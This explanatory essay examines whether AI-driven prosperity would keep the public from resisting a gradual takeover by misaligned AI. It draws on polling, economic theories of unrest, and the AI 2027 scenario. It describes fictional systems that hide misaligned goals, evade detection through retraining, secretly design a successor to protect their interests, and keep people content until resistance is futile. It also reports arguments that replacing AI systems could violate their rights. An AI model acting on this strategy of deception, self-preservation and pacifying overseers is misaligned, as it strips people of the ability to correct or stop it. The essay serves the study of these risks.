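# Public backlash as an obstacle to an AI takeover that relies on prosperity

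## What it means for prosperity to buy acceptance of AI power

AI safety researchers disagree about what the public would do if advanced AI systems gradually took over the running of society. Some expect people to allow it because the same systems would make their lives richer, healthier and more fun. Others expect such a large change to take away people's jobs and social status, leading to protests, populist votes and restrictive laws. The public's response matters because an AI system with harmful goals might for years be too weak to defeat the people who could switch it off, and during that time it would need them not to try.

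### Misaligned AI and gradual takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers and the public want. A goal here is the outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards across many different situations, and having one requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a system. They train it by rewarding some outputs over others, and it may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied the reward, such as a good rating from whoever checks the work. As long as good ratings and good work coincide, the checker cannot easily tell which the system is pursuing.

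*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the usual argument for why an AI with a mistaken goal would seek power and not just do bad work: power and resources help with almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that people would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, so the system gains if they have less.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. This could happen abruptly, if a few systems rapidly invented technologies far stronger than anything humans control. In a gradual takeover, AI systems gain decisive power in steps, with no single attack at the start. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, many alignment researchers worry mainly about the gradual kind, with millions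 or billions of AI copies at work across society. The Institute for Security and Technology's report on warning signs, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also treats gradual emergence as the most likely course.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could slowly lose influence without any coordinated plot by AI systems. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, people have less control through voting and consumer choice, and less leverage from being needed by institutions. Growth can continue throughout, and the apparent prosperity can mask the shift. In a gradual takeover, a misaligned system also stands to gain from this shift and may push it along. The system's misalignment matters because, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, points out, handing decisions to an aligned AI could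 turn out very well. With a misaligned AI, a good outcome would depend on luck.

Such a system would start from a weak position. People own its hardware and supply its electricity. Its developers can retrain it, its customers can cancel, and a government can refuse further permits. Until it can survive these measures by force or stealth, it keeps running only because enough people choose not to act against it. It would therefore do better to be useful than openly hostile. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), describes a misaligned system that attempts nothing dramatic for this reason, though it mainly has to satisfy the staff of one company. The prosperity argument applies the same logic to an entire population, which is much larger and far less orderly.

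### The chain of steps

The argument that prosperity buys acceptance runs like this:

1. AI produces large gains, such as cheaper goods and better medicine.
2. The gains reach most people, and not only investors and engineers.
3. People notice the gains and credit AI with them.
4. They therefore tolerate AI's growing role in firms, public services and government.
5. Governments impose no binding restriction, meaning a rule or refusal that stops AI developers or systems from doing something they would otherwise do.
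6. The AI gains power that nobody can take back.

Economic reasoning explains why people and firms would give AI power better than it explains why the public would accept the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that they empower AI because it cuts costs and raises productivity, and that competition forces hesitant rivals to follow. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates this with a story in which companies begin by letting AI draft emails and go on to automate whole departments. In both accounts, competition drives adoption, which could continue even if a firm's staff and customers resented every stage of it. The prosperity argument therefore needs separate evidence that the gains would spread, that the public would credit AI for them and tolerate its power, and that governments would then not intervene.

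The argument requires all six steps to hold, so it can fail even if each step is likely. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 26 per cent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The chance of a gradual takeover is a different figure, because people might leave AI alone for reasons other than prosperity, such as feeling powerless or being busy. Showing that wealth does not make people grateful would therefore refute this argument for acceptance, but it might do nothing to prevent the takeover.

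An invented town illustrates where the links between prosperity and acceptance of AI power could fail. It has 9,000 people, a clinic with a six-week wait and a council short of money. A company installs an AI system to run the clinic, builds a data centre on the edge of town, and later takes on the council's payroll and planning work.

The wait falls to a day, and the system catches cancers that the old clinic missed. This is a large gain, but if the diagnoses had been no better, the town would only have swapped one bill for another. The data centre's taxes pay for school repairs and lower everyone's rates, and the warehouse that opens beside it brings jobs. If the company had negotiated a tax holiday, however, residents would have had higher electricity bills while the profit went elsewhere, and the thirty clerks the council laid off would have gained nothing.

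Even if the gains spread, residents still have to connect them with AI. A woman whose tumour the system found early has every reason to, but a family with a lower tax bill may thank the mayor, and after two years people are used to a one-day wait at the clinic. Suppose the company then asks the council to let the system order its own equipment and hire its own contractors without a human signature. Hardly anyone might come to the meeting, and the motion would pass. Or the thirty clerks might come with their families and shout it down, even though they all have better healthcare than before.

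The state legislature could still require a human signature on such spending in every town. If it does nothing, the town will have followed a path much like the one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where overseers check AI outputs carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and drop the checks for efficiency. Ten years later, the old doctors have moved away and half the budget comes from the data centre. The council can still legally end the contract, but it would immediately lose the clinic and half its income. If it had paid to keep two doctors and a reserve fund, ending the contract would still be a practical option.

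So far, the town depends on a supplier it can't easily leave, which is unpleasant but familiar. This becomes part of a takeover if the system behind the clinic is misaligned and the same thing has happened in thousands of towns and in banks and ministries. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found that some focus on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The town loses oversight when the signature is dropped, but it reaches the end of the chain only when it has no clear path to regaining control, and residents may not notice when that happens.

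### Approval, acquiescence and salience

An AI takeover that relies on prosperity requires only that people acquiesce to AI power, not that they approve of it. Approval is a favourable opinion. Acquiescence means not acting to stop something, whether or not one likes it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar allowance for states when they write that even autocracies need "popular support or acquiescence". Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people vote or act on, whatever their opinion of it. Backlash is organised or widespread resistance to AI, from votes and protests to sabotage and restrictive laws. It does not include grumbling about AI while using it, however many people do so.

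Many people use AI and still worry about its effects. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, and 24 per cent did so daily. Thirty per cent of respondents said that chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 per cent said that chatbots hurt it. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, and only 16 per cent expected it to be good. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, and that 64 per cent agreed that AI would undermine their sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks.

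Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks national totals like these down by use and shows that many heavy users share non-users' misgivings about AI. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29 per cent expected its effect on the country to be positive and 29 per cent expected it to be negative. Sixty-three per cent of these heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64 per cent of non-users. Non-users were more pessimistic overall, with 54 per cent expecting a negative effect. These figures don't show whether using AI softens people's views, because those who already liked it were presumably more likely to take it up.

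Use is also poor evidence of consent because people may use AI only because they see no way to avoid it. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,055 British adults and found that most thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. The Daily Sabah's report on a 2026 American poll, *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and fears for his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch acquiesces even though nobody has made him richer. An AI system can gain this kind of acquiescence with little effort, but it may be fragile, since it rests on a belief that nothing can be done, and a strike or a ballot measure might quickly change that belief.

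Widespread dislike of AI can have little political effect, partly because voters care more about other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues. But in the same survey, 61 per cent said they disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8 per cent said they liked them. People can care a good deal about a local data centre even if AI ranks low among their national concerns. Local opposition can also grow without people becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people again after about four months, opposition to local data centres had risen from 49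 to 61 per cent, while the share expecting AI to harm the country had not changed significantly.

### Four forms of resistance

Lay-offs are the plainest sign that the gains from AI are not reaching most people, which is the most obvious reason anger over jobs can weaken acceptance of AI power. That anger can also end tolerance among people who do gain. One of the town's clerks might receive a generous pension and still resent having lost a role in the town's life.

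Populist politics, which sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite, also works against tolerance of AI power, and it can bring private resentment into the legislature by giving politicians something to gain from it. This framing already fits AI. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of people in closely contested congressional districts agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite". The statement was loaded, since it also mentioned harmful, addictive products and the manipulation of politics, so the figure is better evidence that the message appeals to people than that most of them would have thought of it themselves.

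Conspiratorial distrust undermines the credit that AI is supposed to earn from the benefits it provides. A resident who believes that the clinic exists to harvest medical records has noticed the one-day wait, but sees it as bait. Larger benefits may not help, because they look like better bait. Such people are awkward to dismiss, because in a gradual takeover the benefits really would come from a system with concealed aims. The conspiracy believer would be closer to the truth than the contented patient, though probably wrong about who was hiding what.

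A regulatory crackdown directly imposes binding restrictions where there were none. By the summer of 2026, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The pauses are binding because they stop construction that companies would otherwise begin, but they do not limit the power at issue, since the systems in existing data centres can still take on new work. Anger, populism and distrust affect an AI system only when somebody turns them into a rule, a refusal or an act of sabotage.

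The chain could also break for reasons unrelated to the public. AI might never produce gains on the scale it requires. Developers might align their systems successfully, or catch a misaligned one in testing. A few people with an obedient AI might seize power first, and *Misalignment or misuse?* weighs this danger against takeover by the AI itself. Or a system might grow strong enough to win by force before anyone's tolerance mattered. Both camps in the dispute over prosperity and backlash set all of these possibilities aside. They assume large gains and a system whose misalignment its developers have failed to detect, and they disagree about what people would then do.

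## The case that prosperity would keep the public quiet

The most detailed story of people settling into life under AI power is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each better at AI research than the last. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Before then, the public is angry for about a year and becomes content only after its anger has failed.

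### A backlash that fails

The first sign of a backlash is a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. AI has created jobs as well as destroyed them, and the stock market has risen 30 per cent in a year, but many people fear that the next systems will replace them. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap system that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Twenty-five per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, though one in ten Americans, mostly young people, now consider an AI a close friend. The White House knows how unpopular AI is, and in August it offers some compensation to people who lose out, by funding job training and unemployment insurance. It also points to the booming stock market, then goes back to racing China.

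This wins little goodwill. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The leak sets off a massive backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. This happens before mass unemployment. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

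The backlash leads to a committee of government officials and OpenBrain managers, and the White House tells the public that a company once out of control now has proper oversight. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem. In November China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning. Congress might have overruled them all, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that it is too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop.

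Prosperity has very little to do with this defeat. Most people dislike the company and want negotiations, but ten people who are worried about China make the decision, and it would have gone the other way if two of them had changed sides. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets past its most dangerous moment before anyone has offered the public much wealth, which weakens the scenario as an example of wealth pacifying the public.

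### From anger to contentment

*AI 2027* describes a holiday season of "incredible optimism" just two months after the leak, with a booming economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps. By then Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designed to protect Agent-4's interests, is advising senior politicians and military leaders. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, and hardly anyone listens because earlier fears about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes never came true.

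In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and people begin losing their jobs to it. But copies of Agent-5 inside the government manage the transition so well that "people are happy to be replaced". Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice become unusually generous to those who have lost out. New medicines arrive every week. Displaced workers can earn enormous salaries building robot factories in special economic zones, where Agent-5 instructs them through their phones and glasses. By late 2029 the robots can work with almost no human help. Some people still pretend to do their jobs, and the rest live on a luxurious basic income. Most of those who are still frightened or unhappy turn to extraordinary new entertainment rather than post angry messages, which change nothing.

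People also naturally trust AI more with every week that passes without treachery. After a long run of uneventful weeks, many would relax, even though the run would be weak evidence that the AI was aligned. A misaligned system that was waiting until it could not lose would produce the same run.

The story also suggests an answer to the question of why the owners of all this wealth would share it. Human owners might well not, because they would be giving up profits they wanted to keep. But according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Agent-5 puts reliability far ahead of speed, because humans still have nuclear weapons and could stop it permanently, while it loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. By the same logic, it would have reason to keep the population content, since this lowers the risk of being stopped and an AI that expects to control everything later loses very little by being generous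 first.

Even so, in the scenario, humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, before the public release of Agent-5 and well before the basic income. This reverses the order of steps in the prosperity argument, because the AI already has most of the power it needs by the time ordinary people benefit. Prosperity then keeps them calm while the AI builds the robots that will make their opinion irrelevant. In 2030 it expands into the places where people live. According to the scenario, this would have sparked resistance earlier, but by then trillions of dollars are at stake and the AI has captured the government and the media, so it gets permission with little trouble.

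### Giving up control a little at a time

In other versions of the argument, the benefits come early and nobody needs to hide a plot. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI that relieves people of the fatigue of making decisions. They let it choose their dinner, job, partner and vote, and they become "happy slaves". The paper grants that one might expect resistance, but cites recent trends as a sign that people are too eager to trade liberty for convenience and escapism. Convenience could pacify even people who haven't benefited from economic growth, since someone who has lost his job can still enjoy having his evenings planned. But people's willingness to let an app pick a restaurant is weak evidence that they would let it pick a president, because a bad restaurant choice does little harm and they can ignore the app the next day.

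*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests why people might never find a good moment to object. They lose control gradually, through small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money. Competition pushes firms to replace human managers with AI, and once AI sets the pace, everyone needs more of it to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse. It is hard to protest against a company buying one more scheduling system. Data centres are an easier target, which may be why opposition to them rose in the Annenberg surveys while general pessimism about AI did not.

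Some defenders of this view describe a bargain in which people adopt AI systems that seek a little power for themselves, provided that the same systems bring large benefits soon. They think perfect alignment is probably unattainable, and that people won't insist on it or wait forever for it. They expect that people may pass laws to slow the change but won't support stopping it. People would accept a small further loss of control each year, mostly without deciding to, and the losses would compound. If humans gave up, say, 5 per cent of their remaining control every year, they would have about half of it left after fourteen years and a tenth after forty-five. AI systems might also become legal persons along the way, and replacing them would then violate their rights.

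Critics of the bargain reply that people would rightly be frightened if powerful AI systems clearly had long-term preferences of their own, and that governments would refuse to let companies rapidly build powerful agents that neither leaders nor citizens controlled. They also argue that if an AI takes a cut for itself, somebody can train a competitor that doesn't. On this view, humans might lose about 5 per cent of their control once, then use mostly aligned systems to align the next ones properly, so the loss never compounds. The critics also expect many people to favour slowing AI down at some point, possibly after it has cured all diseases and made everyone very rich. People who already had most of what they wanted from AI would have less to gain from taking further risks, so prosperity would give them a reason to stop.

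Defenders of the bargain agree with its critics that people would be alarmed and would try to slow AI down, but they deny that a pause could last for centuries. The critics don't expect a permanent pause either, but they think that even four years of using very powerful AI could achieve a great deal, including better alignment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. A short-lived public scare might be enough to prevent a takeover if a few years of work would solve alignment, but if nobody can ever solve it completely, even a determined public would only delay one.

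The critics' reply also depends on people being able to see what an AI prefers. In *AI 2027*, the systems hide their goals, and once the early warning signs are gone, the public has nothing specific to fear. The reply applies better to AI systems that openly ask for property and rights than to ones that seem to want nothing for themselves.

### How popular AI companies would be

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds the scenario's race ending realistic on the whole but is puzzled by OpenBrain's low approval rating. Harms expects AI companies and their models to be much better at public relations. In Harms's version, the company has a positive rating by 2028. Systems as capable as Agent-5 have won over as many people as they can, especially leaders, and a large part of the population treats an AI as a good friend or romantic partner.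 Opponents of AI are a minority and keep quiet for fear of becoming outcasts.

Keeping the public quiet this way doesn't require basic income or even economic growth, but it does require AI to be extremely persuasive. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids that assumption, and its story is meant to be plausible even if Agent-5 is no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Harms that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would only get worse as people started losing their jobs. This is a reasonable defence of the scenario's account of 2027, but it is hard to reconcile with its account of 2028, when people are losing their jobs and are happy about it. The scenario's explanation for the change is that Agent-5 is now managing the job losses, so the plausibility of the public's reaction depends almost entirely on how good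 that management is.

Gallup's question about the country's most important problem measures salience, so a person can be terrified of AI and still answer "inflation". Harms is therefore too quick to conclude from the 20 per cent who name AI that the vast majority still don't take it seriously. The AI Futures Project points out that only 1 per cent named climate change in a poll in early 2025. It forecast that just 4 per cent would name AI in 2027 in response to advanced hacking systems, which Gallup's polling can test. By this standard, 20 per cent would be a very high level of concern, and in the scenario it is enough to put AI at the top of the list.

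Harms and the AI Futures Project could disagree about all this and still expect the same ending, because OpenBrain doesn't need to be liked. It keeps its chips, electricity and government contract even as its net approval rating heads for −40. Higher approval would make a takeover safer for the AI, since fewer people would be looking for a reason to stop it, but in the scenario public acquiescence is enough.

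They also agree that real events would be messier. Harms calls the scenario unrealistically smooth and lists shocks that could slow things down, including a war over Taiwan and drastic regulation. The AI Futures Project accepts the general point and explains why *AI 2027* leaves such shocks out. If a market crash, a Taiwan war and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening, a story that always takes the most likely next step will include none of them. Yet there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one will happen, if they are independent. The story's lack of effective unrest is therefore weak evidence that its writers think the public would stay quiet. The writers also accept Anton Leicht's point that backlash could slow AI, though they expect most of the development to happen before the public sees it.

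### Whether people would be paid, and whether they would accept it

*AI 2027* argues at length that the economic gains would be enormous. To estimate how fast a robot economy could double in size, the scenario looks at existing industry, where a car plant needs under a year to turn out vehicles that together weigh about as much as the plant itself. Growth on that scale would also give governments the money for generous payments, but the scenario does much less to show that governments would make them. Kulveit and colleagues mention share ownership, redistribution and basic income as ways people might still benefit while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, but only as possibilities. Some defenders of a gradual handover add charity, help from relatives and jobs in which customers prefer a human, and expect vast prosperity to make these sources of income enough.

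People who lose their jobs also lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. The size of any payments they receive then depends on their votes, for as long as votes count, and on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. A misaligned AI that needed the public to stay calm might keep the payments generous for a while, but only once it had enough influence over public spending. Until then, human politicians would set the budget, and taxpayers and company owners would lobby them to keep it small.

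The prosperity argument depends heavily on how soon a superhuman administrator arrives after the first serious job losses. In *AI 2027* the gap is less than a year, because AI research speeds up so sharply. If the same change took ten years, people would spend most of that time with the retraining schemes of August 2027 rather than the basic income of 2029, and they could respond in several elections. The argument is therefore strongest when AI progress is very fast, although a fast change also gives people less time to get used to it.

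The claim that people would accept the payments has even less support. The scenario gives one sentence to the happiness of replaced workers and doesn't discuss how a former manager feels about pretending to manage. A basic income could fully replace a person's salary and still leave them with lower social status, which money alone may not restore. Most respondents in Rainie and Anderson's survey already expected AI to undermine their sense of purpose. Entertainment might distract people from this, or Agent-5 might find them new roles they valued. But the scenario's example of a new role is a construction job that has excellent pay, lasts about a year, and involves taking detailed orders from an AI.

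## The case that rapid change would provoke resistance instead

Petr Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues on sociological grounds that these stories of a quiet public leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens their way of life. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) directs this objection at *Gradual Disempowerment* and at an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička credits both accounts with taking economics, culture and politics seriously, but complains that hardly anyone in them resists the slide towards catastrophe.

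### From grievance to resistance

Both accounts rely on feedback, in which a change sets off more change, as when one firm's automation pushes its rivals to automate. Jedlička reads the feedback in these accounts as always making the danger worse. But feedback can also slow a change, as when lay-offs anger voters, who then elect a council that cancels the next AI contract, and the lay-offs slow down. A forecast that leaves this out will show AI's power rising smoothly, no matter how angry people would be.

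People's response also depends on what they believe AI is doing, even if they are wrong. Jedlička compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people will be angry at AI if they believe it caused 200 layoffs that were really the result of a company's bad investment. This is a problem for the prosperity argument, which needs people to credit AI for its benefits, because they may also blame it for other people's mistakes. But people can also blame something else for harm that AI caused. Workers who lose their jobs to AI and blame immigrants will vote for tighter borders rather than limits on AI.

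Anger becomes a political force when people organise around it, and organising takes a shared identity, money and a political opening. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence, opposed by "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI companies. Many of the radicals would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines. The loyalists would have more money and more influence over government. In the invented town, the warehouse workers and anyone who cared about the council's budget would probably be loyalists, so a vote to cancel the clinic's contract could easily fail.

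Prosperity may do little about another source of resistance, which psychologists call reactance. Jack Brehm's work in the 1960s introduced the term for the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. A patient who would happily have chosen the AI clinic may demand a human doctor after learning that there no longer is one. Better diagnoses wouldn't necessarily help, because the complaint is about having no choice. Jedlička expects reactance where AI systems look after people in ways that feel bossy or intrusive.

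People feel reactance only if they value a freedom and notice that they are losing it. The people in *When Autonomy Breaks* who gladly let AI plan their lives do neither. An AI clinic that kept one human doctor, with a three-week wait, might never provoke reactance. Jedlička also accepts that people may grow attached to AI instead, and cites a study in which children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Adults who had grown up with such companions might well defend AI. Jedlička doesn't estimate which reaction would be more common.

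Resistance could also begin before AI has done much harm. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, such as when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, after which society changes profoundly. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectation of the technological singularity becomes strong enough to change how companies build AI or how governments control it. Predictions of runaway AI could then lead people to prevent it. This supports the case for backlash, because early resistance would face a weaker AI. But expectations can also speed up AI development. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 largely because it expects China to catch up.

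Early action matters even more because political and technical choices become hard to undo. Jedlička gives the example of the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between British railways over track width. A law requiring human signatures on AI spending might last in the same way if legislators passed it before anyone depended on AI to sign.

Jedlička does not claim that public resistance would stop AI. Present protests are too small to do so, and a larger uprising might fail and strengthen the existing order for decades. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's welfare systems and labour protections might offset much of the harm from lost jobs, while China's Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. A gradual takeover could also proceed quietly for years before a sudden revolt. This makes the argument hard to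 test, since both early unrest and years of calm would be consistent with it. The paper gives good reason to distrust predictions of a smooth future, but it does not estimate how likely resistance would be to succeed.

### Growth as a cause of instability

The idea that growth can cause unrest is much older than the dispute over AI. In *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, the economist Mancur Olson (1963) attacked the view, then common among scholars and officials, that growth makes countries politically stable. He argued that rapid growth weakens the families, classes and guilds to which people are loyal, and that it redistributes wealth faster than prestige and political power. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), a later essay on the article, explains that Olson expected trouble from people on the way up as well as those on the way down.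 The newly rich may have money without the standing they think should come with it.

Growth can also leave many people poorer in absolute terms. Suppose five people earn $10,000, $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 and $18,000, and a boom changes their incomes to $9,000, $10,000, $12,000, $20,000 and $49,000. Average income has risen from $14,000 to $20,000, but three of the five are worse off. Olson added that a country must consume less to invest more, and that prices in a boom often rise faster than wages. An AI boom could hurt people in these ways while companies spend heavily on data centres and drive up electricity bills. If AI then made most goods very cheap, the financial losses might disappear, though not the loss of status.

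Olson relied on a few striking cases of fast growth before a revolution, including Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, but Russia was also losing a world war. The American Interest considers the argument at least half right, though it faults Olson for using Communist vote totals from postwar Czechoslovakia, where the regime controlled elections. It also notes that Victorian Britain and postwar Japan and West Germany grew without such upheavals, and credits their clear, settled rules. Olson himself thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone.

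Cross-country comparisons give the theory little support. Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1992), in *Political Instability and Economic Growth*, studied 113 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found significantly lower growth where and when governments were likely to collapse. This may be because instability deters investors, so very fast growth could still be dangerous. But if booms had a strong tendency to topple governments, that would push the correlation in the opposite direction. *Olson—Huntington Hypothesis on a Bell-Shaped Relationship Between the Level of Economic Development* reports that instability rises with income in poorer countries and falls with it in richer ones. If that pattern holds, the countries that lead in AI should be fairly stable. But the study compares levels of income, and AI could bring faster growth than any rich country has experienced.

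### The tunnel effect

Another economist, Albert Hirschman, explained how the same people could welcome growth at first and turn against it later. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) begins with a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts moving, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and eventually many become furious and some cross illegally into the right lane. Hirschman called the early pleasure in other people's progress the tunnel effect.

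A survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas in February 1961 found people in the hopeful stage. Nearly half said their own situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it had stayed much the same. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, mainly because friends or other Brazilians had found jobs.

Hope can turn to anger even while everyone is getting richer. Suppose clerks and engineers both earn $50,000, and AI then raises engineers' pay by $10,000 a year and clerks' pay by $1,000 a year. The clerks value their own raises in full. They also count a share of the gap between the two groups as money they will eventually get. This share starts at half and halves every two years as they lose hope. But they also resent the gap, and each dollar of it bothers them as much as losing 20 cents.

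| Year | Clerks' pay | Engineers' pay | Clerks' raises so far | Value of hope | Cost of resentment | Clerks' satisfaction, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $52,000 | $70,000 | +$2,000 | +$4,500 | −$3,600 | +$2,900 |
| 4 | $54,000 | $90,000 | +$4,000 | +$4,500 | −$7,200 | +$1,300 |
| 6 | $56,000 | $110,000 | +$6,000 | +$3,375 | −$10,800 | −$1,425 |
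| 8 | $58,000 | $130,000 | +$8,000 | +$2,250 | −$14,400 | −$4,150 |

The clerks are happiest after about two years. After five years, they feel no better off than at the start, although they earn $5,000 more. No recession or scandal has caused this change. Hirschman stressed that time alone can make people less satisfied, so rulers may get no warning and may mistake the early calm for lasting support.

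But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If the clerks didn't resent the gap, their satisfaction would keep rising with their pay. If they did resent it but got raises of $2,000 a year, their satisfaction would never fall below its starting level, even if the gap grew by $8,000 a year. A misaligned AI with enough influence over pay could therefore keep them fairly content at modest cost.

Michael Rothschild's mathematical appendix to the essay covers a harsher case, in which the slower group's income doesn't rise at all. The group's well-being after *t* years is:

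W(t) = constant + (β + γηe^(−ht))gt

Here *g* is the growth rate of the other group's income, and β is how the slower group feels about that income in itself, which is negative if they feel envy. γ is the weight on expected future income, η is the initial strength of hope, and *h* is the rate at which hope fades. Without envy, the slower group's well-being peaks after 1/*h* years and then sinks back to where it began, but any envy makes it eventually fall without limit.

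Without envy, the time at which well-being peaks doesn't depend on the growth rate *g*, so faster growth makes people more hopeful but doesn't keep them hopeful for longer. If hope fades at a rate of 25 per cent a year, well-being peaks after four years, whether the boom is large or small. Hope alone might give an AI two years of calm, but an AI that needed twenty would have to let the slower group catch up or at least gain something.

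Hirschman expected the tunnel effect, in which people take others' gains as a sign that their own will follow, to be strong only where those who fall behind can imagine themselves among the winners. It is weak if most of the gains go to foreigners or to one ethnic group, or if people attribute success to favouritism. It can also weaken as a few large firms come to dominate an economy. The effect would probably be weak for AI, since a few companies own the leading systems and people in most countries would be watching foreigners get rich. Workers replaced by an AI would also struggle to imagine themselves in its place. Some people might resent others' gains from the start, as Hirschman thought could happen in societies where people assume that one group's gain must be another's loss. But these conditions matter less for benefits that reach people directly, such as a clinic with a one-day wait,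 which everyone in a town can use even if their pay never rises.

The theory also doesn't predict when the anger would come. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) found that the Chinese public was generally satisfied with rising inequality, but that it was unclear how long this would last. Most Chinese incomes had been rising quickly for decades, and, as with the clerks, this might be enough to put off the anger indefinitely.

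### Stigma and violence

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller expects public anger to work mainly through shame. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Miller argues that lost jobs, AI-generated pornography and AI-assisted violence could lead the public to see AI research as evil. Researchers would leave for careers that didn't horrify their families, investors would sell their shares, and everyone from cloud providers to caterers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Tough laws would then be easier to pass and enforce. Miller thinks stigma could delay AI more than regulation alone, partly because AI researchers are used to admiration and have little practice coping with hatred.

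Miller's precedents include chemical weapons and human cloning, which governments restricted fairly easily once the public found them repugnant. But unlike chatbots today, neither was part of ordinary people's daily lives. A reader objected that Miller's reasoning about sex would have predicted bans on the internet and video games, and that AI's huge potential benefits give companies a strong reason to continue. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI were speculative and that a public that despised AI wouldn't believe in them. This reply is weak against the prosperity argument, in which the benefits have already arrived.

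Another reader expected a backlash but doubted it would be well aimed or coordinated enough to matter, because misuse of narrower AI systems would trigger it, while most of the danger lies elsewhere. Miller is also unsure whether people's instinct to shun wrongdoers can work among billions of people, though a few million committed activists might be enough. Shaming researchers would achieve less if AI systems were doing most of the research, as they are in *AI 2027* by the time of the leak.

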